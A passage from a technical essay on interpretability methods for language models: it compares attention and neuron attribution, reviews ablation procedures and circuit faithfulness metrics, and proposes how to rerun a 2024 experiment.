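Their own score can exceed 100 because components that work against the answer are still off. In the two middle rows, which test sufficiency, restoring active heads brought back most of the probability, while restoring active neurons did no better than chance. These results are weaker evidence for attention than they appear, because the model has 1,024 heads and about 460,000 neurons, so each head is a far larger part of it. High activation is also a poor guide to which neurons matter, as Dai and colleagues found in BERT. In the test of necessity, removing the most active neurons did as much damage as removing the most active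 heads.

Neurons and attention can be compared more fairly when attention is divided into smaller units. *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Zeping Yu and Sophia Ananiadou, 2024) divides attention outputs into neuron-like parts and scores each part by how much it raises the log probability of the answer. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) divides each attention head into channels, one for each dimension of its value vectors. Like a neuron, a channel has a varying activation and a fixed write direction, so channels and neurons can be ranked together. Oskin's main model has the design of GPT-2 Small, with 36,864 neurons and 9,216 attention channels.

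For 115 predictions, Oskin asked three questions and got three different median counts.

- How many components carry 90% of the answer's score? The count is 53.
- How many of the top-ranked components does it take, removed together, to change the prediction? The count is 13.
- How many components can produce the prediction when all others at that position are off? The count is 8.

The figure of 53 is small partly because of how Oskin treats contributions that cancel. Suppose that three components add 6, 3 and 1 points to the answer's score, 50 others add 0.2 each, and another 50 subtract 0.2 each. The net total is 10, and the top two components reach 90% of it. Counting only the positive contributions gives a total of 20, and reaching 90% takes 43 components. Ignoring the signs gives a total of 30, and reaching 90% takes 88. In Oskin's model, the median is 53 by the first method, 11,974 by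 the second and 23,971 by the third. Oskin argues, perhaps rightly, that the cancelling contributions mostly keep the residual stream organised and aren't part of the answer.

The count of 13 is lower because a prediction changes as soon as another answer has more support, which can happen long before the original answer has lost 90% of its own. The other components made up for about half of the expected loss. Oskin shows that the 13 are necessary as a group, but not that any one of them is necessary on its own.

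The count of 8 comes from a search that starts with components whose removal changes the answer, adds the components needed to activate them, and then removes any that aren't necessary. So few can be enough because switching off the rest also switches off the components that push the prediction toward other tokens. Eight random components never reproduced the prediction. The eight with the largest direct contributions did so only 7% of the time, probably because the components that activate them were switched off. Oskin excluded the 12% of predictions that needed only the token's own embedding, a check that the 2024 experiment did not include.

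Between two thirds and three quarters of the members of these sets were neurons, and the rest were attention channels. Since 80% of all components in the main model are neurons, attention is somewhat overrepresented. But when Oskin started the search from random components, it usually succeeded again, and in a fifth of cases the new set shared no members with the old one. One such set therefore can't show how much of the original prediction came from neurons and how much from attention. In twelve models by other developers, with up to 7 billion parameters, the median set size ranged from 2 to 16. Oskin left out the Pythia family, which includes one of the three models in the 2024 experiment, because its attention and MLP layers process the same input in parallel.

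The count of eight also covers only one token position. At every earlier position, all 46,080 components worked normally, and the attention channels in the set could read the results. Counting a channel as one component also leaves out the computation of its head's attention weights. If the model had to complete "Beats Music is owned by", the neurons that gather information about the company at its name would all be active, but none would count among the eight. Oskin acknowledges this limit and estimates that a prediction traced all the way back uses 1% to 3% of a model.

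## What an attribution method would have to show

Researchers test each tracing method differently, so the scores are hard to compare. For example, Oskin's counts of 53, 13 and 8 components all describe the same predictions. Anyone who claims that an attribution method for attention explains what a list of neurons misses would have to show seven things.

1. The chosen components do better than random ones of the same total size, and better than a model that always gives the same answer.
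2. The result holds for stated layers, token positions and replacement values.
3. The components are both sufficient and complete.
4. The result holds up when one ablates attention and neurons together.
5. Adding attention to the explanation helps more than adding the same amount of neurons.
6. The explanation covers why the heads attend where they do.
7. It predicts what will happen on new inputs and under new interventions.

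Published methods or circuits have failed each of these tests.

### Random components and constant answers

In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, a random neuron preserved about as many predictions as the top-ranked one.

Rankings based on attention weights can do even worse. Jantsch and colleagues ranked the input tokens of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by importance. They then blanked out either the top-ranked tokens or all the others, and measured the probability of the correct next token. The table gives the difference between the two results, so a higher figure means a better ranking.

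| Ranking of the tokens | Factual sentences | Questions about a passage |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.6 | 1.8 |
| Attention rollout | 2.5 | 28.9 |
| Average attention from the last token | 19.2 | 72.4 |
| Jantsch and colleagues' method | 28.1 | 74.8 |

Rollout did worse than chance on factual sentences. On questions about a passage, averaging the attention weights worked almost as well as the best method, perhaps because the model can find the answer in the text. A good result on one kind of task is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on another.

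The comparison with a constant answer matters most when one label is common, as on AVeriTeC.

### What the ablation removes

Yu and colleagues' preprint doesn't specify which layers and positions they ablated, and such details can change a result completely.

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same ablation procedure. They then varied the procedure for a well-known circuit of 26 heads in GPT-2 Small, which completes sentences like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Its discoverers had reported that the circuit recovers 87% of the model's lead for the right name over the wrong one. Other reasonable procedures gave scores above 100% or below 0%. Scores also differed greatly between individual sentences under the same procedure.

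The choice of ablation partly defines the task. Zero ablation deletes the information that the next word should be a name, so the circuit has to include the components that supply it. If the replacement values come from similar sentences about other people, that information remains, and the circuit only has to pick the right name. Both methods are legitimate, but they can identify different circuits.

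Later work confirms the problem. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) scored four circuits for the same task with three kinds of replacement value: those used in mean ablation, those used in resample ablation, and constants trained to keep the output close to the full model's. A perfect score is 1.

| How researchers found the circuit | Mean | Resample | Trained constants |
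|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Removing connections one by one (ACDC) | 1.17 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Estimating effects with gradients (EAP-IG) | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Learning which connections to prune (Edge Pruning) | 1.49 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

With mean ablation, Edge Pruning's circuit is the furthest from 1. With resample ablation, Edge Pruning's circuit is almost perfect and the handmade circuit is the worst.

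The choice of replacement value also affects the results of large ablations. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, ablated a random half of the units inside the attention layers of OPT-1.3B, a larger version of one of Yu and colleagues' models. Replacing the units' activations with zeros or averages reduced the model's accuracy at predicting the next token from 55% to about 42%, while using activations from random or machine-written text reduced it to between 26% and 30%. Zeros may do less damage here because most of these units have activations centred on zero. MLP neurons behave differently, so this doesn't show that zeros did little damage in the 2024 experiment. A result that appears with only one kind of replacement value may be caused by that value.

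### Sufficient and complete

Arora and colleagues calculate faithfulness and completeness with the same formula:

score = (L − L₀) / (L₁ − L₀)

Here L₁ is the intact model's average lead and L₀ is the lead with every component under study ablated. For faithfulness, L is the lead with only the circuit working. For completeness, L is the lead with only the circuit ablated. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

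Suppose the intact model has a lead of 5 points, and ablating everything under study reduces the lead to 1. The table shows two circuits that each pass one test and fail the other.

| Circuit | Lead with only the circuit | Lead without the circuit | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a backup outside it | 4.8 | 4.0 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Is one half of a pair that only works together | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

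The first circuit can produce the answer on its own, but removing it makes little difference to the model's answer. The second circuit is necessary, although it has no effect on its own.

Real methods differ in the same way. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) introduced JuntaLearner, a method that learns which attention heads matter by replacing the activations of candidate circuits. The paper compared it with *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which learns by replacing everything outside the circuit. Across 15 combinations of model and task, the two had almost the same average faithfulness, 0.59 for JuntaLearner and 0.58 for Matryoshka attribution, but JuntaLearner scored higher on necessity (1 minus completeness), with 0.65 against 0.55. These averages give extra weight to small circuits.

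A circuit can also pass both tests because it contains heads that the model needs for almost every task. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore subtract the average damage that removing a circuit does to other tasks. In Qwen3-1.7B, one version of EAP-IG found circuits that were about as necessary as the best method's on four of five tasks, but on three of the five, removing the circuit damaged the other tasks more than the one it was supposed to explain.

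### Ablating attention and neurons together

Ordinary ablation can rank a backup above the component it backs up. Using it on GPT-2 Small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues scored the name movers, which copy the right name to the output, at 0.14 and their backups at 0.74. When they instead ablated heads in varying groups and held some later heads at their normal values so that those heads couldn't compensate, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

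Attention and neurons may be able to substitute for each other, so finding out what attention adds requires comparing the intact model with versions that lack attention, neurons or both. Vaidyanathan and colleagues' main experiments covered only attention heads, so they don't show what attention adds.

A fair comparison also has to control for size, since a larger circuit is more likely to include something useful. A head in GPT-2 Small has as many parameters as 128 neurons, leaving out biases, so the comparison should match a circuit of 1,280 neurons with one of 640 neurons and 5 heads. It must also ablate the heads outside each circuit. If all attention keeps running, as it did in Arora and colleagues' test, the neuron circuit already has the output of every head, and adding heads to it can't improve its score.

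Whole heads may well do worse in such a comparison. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for circuit methods, measures a circuit's size as its share of the model's connections, and counts a whole component as all the connections that lead out of it. Circuits of whole components did much worse than circuits of selected connections, probably because each component used up so much of the permitted size.

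### Why the heads attend where they do

The handmade circuit for the name task includes the name movers and the heads that steer them away from the repeated name, but it still fails to reproduce most of GPT-2 Small's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 26,000 new sentences. The model got 225 of them wrong, and the circuit gave the same wrong name in only 14% of those cases.

They then searched for heads to add at particular token positions. With 63 additions, the circuit reproduced 75% of the mistakes, compared with between 17% and 41% for random additions of the same kind. The 63 additions lowered the circuit's agreement with the model's correct answers only from 99.3% to 98.9%.

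The larger circuit reproduced 137 more of the model's mistakes than the original did. In 120 of these cases, the original circuit gave the wrong name when Zhang and colleagues supplied its name movers' queries with the altered steering signal from the larger circuit. The original circuit already contained the heads that copied the wrong name, but it lacked part of what made them attend to that name.

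An apparently irrelevant word was part of the reason. In a sentence with "gave a bone to", Zhang and colleagues replaced what the added heads read at "bone" with what they would have read at "snack". Such substitutions restored the right name in 107 of the 137 cases. Listing the name movers, or showing how much each one contributed, would not have revealed the word's effect.

### New inputs and the model's mistakes

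If a researcher chooses a circuit because it matches a model on certain inputs, a good match on those inputs is weak evidence. The circuit should also match the model on inputs not used to choose it, including some that the model gets wrong.

When a model rarely makes mistakes, a circuit can agree with it almost all the time without reproducing any of them. GPT-2 Small gets about 0.9% of Zhang and colleagues' name sentences wrong, so a circuit that always picked the right name would agree with the model 99.1% of the time. With mean ablation, the four circuits matched 97.3% to 99.5% of the model's correct answers, but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its mistakes.

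The rarity of mistakes doesn't fully explain why circuits reproduce them less often than correct answers. Zhang and colleagues searched for a circuit on difficult science questions, 38% of which Gemma-2-2B got wrong. The circuit with 1% of the model's connections reproduced 80% of its correct answers but only 54% of its mistakes. Some mistakes are also close calls, which a small change can reverse. When Zhang and colleagues compared right and wrong answers that the model had favored by similar margins, several of the gaps on science questions shrank or disappeared, but the gaps on the name task remained.

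Yu and colleagues could apply this test to CommonsenseQA by reporting survival separately for right and wrong answers.

An explanation should also predict the results of interventions that nobody has tried yet. If it attributes an answer to a head that attends to "bone", a researcher should be able to use it to forecast how often replacing that word will change the answer, and then run the experiment.

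### What the benchmark results show

Mueller and colleagues' Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark lets researchers compare circuit methods on the same tasks: the name sentences, arithmetic, questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 8B. Researchers submit circuits of several sizes, and the organisers score them on a private test set. For the name sentences, this set has names and objects that don't appear in the public data.

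Two numbers summarise how faithfulness f changes with k, the circuit's share of the model's connections:

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk and CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

CPR (circuit performance ratio) rewards circuits for favouring the right answer, even when they favour it more strongly than the full model does. CMD (circuit-model distance) penalises any departure from the full model, so 0 is best. CMD is usually the better measure for explaining a prediction.

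Current methods are much better than chance. On the name task in GPT-2 Small, random circuits have a CMD of 0.75, compared with 0.03 for EAP-IG. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report further gains from combining several methods and from dropping connections whose effect is sometimes positive and sometimes negative. But one of the strongest entries did worse than a simple gradient method on the colour questions in Llama-3.1 8B, scoring 0.45 compared with 0.09. Arora and colleagues (2026) found that RelP, the method behind their neuron circuits, did best among the attribution methods they compared on the benchmark. The method in *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) roughly matched the gradient methods on three tasks.

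The ranking of methods still depends on which summary score is used. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared JuntaLearner with Matryoshka attribution on twelve combinations of model and task from the benchmark. Matryoshka attribution had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits favoured the right answer more strongly than the full model did. The sum of 1 − CMD over the twelve combinations was 9.1 for JuntaLearner and 1.0 for Matryoshka attribution. Matryoshka attribution was again ahead on faithfulness under a third score, which gives small circuits more weight and ignores any excess over the full model.

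These results are good evidence that the methods find components that matter. They are weaker evidence about attention and neurons, because the benchmark usually treats a whole MLP layer as a single component. It also uses "neuron" for any dimension of an internal vector, including those in attention layers. Its two summary metrics are both based on faithfulness, so they don't test whether the model can perform the task without the circuit.

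### Attention-only attribution and whole circuits

A method that covers only attention should not be expected to explain an entire prediction. Researchers should specify whether its scores measure attention weights or attention outputs, and the method should predict what happens when someone blocks attention to a word or ablates a head. Researchers can leave the neurons running during these tests, as long as they say so in their conclusion.

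For example, Zhang and colleagues left all the MLP layers working when they tested the 26-head circuit, so the heads are at best sufficient with the neurons intact. Arora and colleagues' 200 neurons are sufficient with attention intact. Even in the same model, two such results wouldn't establish a whole circuit. Either set might depend on components the other leaves out, so ablating everything outside both sets at once could destroy the prediction.

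All seven tests apply to a whole circuit. One has to ablate unselected components of both kinds at every position and check what the embeddings and biases can do alone. The circuit should also be complete and include whatever determines the important attention weights.

The two standards coincide in a transformer that has no MLP layers. Zhang and colleagues tested a handmade circuit of eight heads in a four-layer model of this kind, on the task of predicting the next argument name in a description of a Python function. With mean ablation, the circuit had an almost perfect faithfulness of 1.02, but it reproduced only 77% of the model's correct answers and 36% of its mistakes. A circuit can therefore match the model's average lead while getting many individual predictions wrong, even when there are no neurons to leave out.

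### Whether a partial explanation is enough

Probably no current method would pass all seven tests on a large model, and completeness may be the wrong goal. Jacovi and Goldberg, for example, would rather ask how faithful a method is, and for which inputs, than demand a perfect one.

A partial explanation can be enough for a monitor, a program that checks a model's internal activity for signs of trouble. A monitor is useful if it raises the alarm at the right times, even if it explains little about the rest of the model.

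Even a partial explanation needs to be tested on new inputs and on the model's mistakes. A monitor is most valuable when a model goes wrong, and the circuits for the name task usually failed to reproduce the model's mistakes.

A useful partial explanation is not enough to show that attention explains what neurons miss, because any other component that was still active could also have produced the predictions that survived ablation.

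### Rerunning the 2024 experiment

Yu and colleagues want to know why predictions survive without MLP neurons. A larger set of ablations could show why, so testing their hypothesis doesn't require a new attribution method.

Qwen3-1.7B would be a practical first model because it is open and small enough to test thoroughly, and its MLP layers have no biases, which removes one possible source of the surviving predictions. Repeating the experiment on OPT-125m would show whether any difference from the 2024 results comes from the new procedure or the new model. A larger open model could follow.

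The researchers would train a classifier with the model, as in 2024, and then leave both unchanged. In the main ablation, they would replace every neuron's activation, in every layer and at every position. To ablate attention as well, they could replace each head's attention weights with its average weights over many texts of similar length, as Hassid and colleagues did in their version of Wiegreffe and Pinter's uniform-weights test. The heads would still move content between positions, but their attention weights would no longer depend on the text. Removing attention entirely would be uninformative, because the last position would then have information only about its own token.

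The intact model and three ablated versions would give the following possible results.

| Neurons replaced, usual attention weights | Neurons replaced, average attention weights | Neurons working, average attention weights | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | Survives or fails | The predictions need neurons, so attention can't explain them alone |
| Survives | Survives | Survives or fails | Mixing the embeddings in a fixed way is enough for the classifier |
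| Survives | Fails | Fails | The prediction needs attention weights that fit the input, and can do without neurons |
| Survives | Fails | Survives | Either the neurons or the attention weights are enough, so neither deserves sole credit |

Only the third result would clearly support the claim that attention produced the predictions. The first would suggest that Yu and colleagues had left important neurons active. To check this, the researchers should also ablate one layer at a time, and all layers at the last position only. If predictions survive these narrower ablations but not the full one, the remaining neurons probably explain the 2024 result.

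"Survives" should mean that the ablated model clearly beats both a constant answer and a classifier based only on which words occur in the text. Researchers should report accuracy, the average lead, and agreement with the original model's answers, both right and wrong. On AVeriTeC, they should also report results for each label separately. They should repeat every test with zero, mean and resample ablation, and with several training runs.

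Researchers could also test the neuron ranking by keeping only the top 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 neurons, then removing the same sets, with random sets of each size as controls. If keeping the top 1,000 neurons preserved far more predictions than keeping 1,000 random ones, the 2024 result would partly reflect the decision to keep only one neuron.

If the model still makes the same predictions without the neurons, another run should test whether the attention layers compensated for the loss. Researchers would replace the neurons again, but hold every attention output at its value from the intact model. If the prediction now fails, the attention layers must have preserved it earlier by changing their output, and their contribution in the damaged model would be a poor guide to their contribution in the intact model. If the prediction still holds, the result is harder to interpret, because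 the fixed attention outputs already include the effects of earlier neurons.

The three original tasks can't show whether attention stores knowledge, so the researchers should add factual sentences that the model completes correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", and use the model's own next-token prediction instead of a classifier. If the model still recalled the facts with all neurons replaced, the knowledge would have to be in the attention matrices, the embeddings or the final step that produces the next-token scores.

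The answer may differ between tasks. The second result in the table is a serious possibility on MNLI, because a baseline that ignores word order does fairly well there. The first result seems more likely on factual sentences, at least in models like GPT-2, where MLP layers gathered most of the information about the subject.
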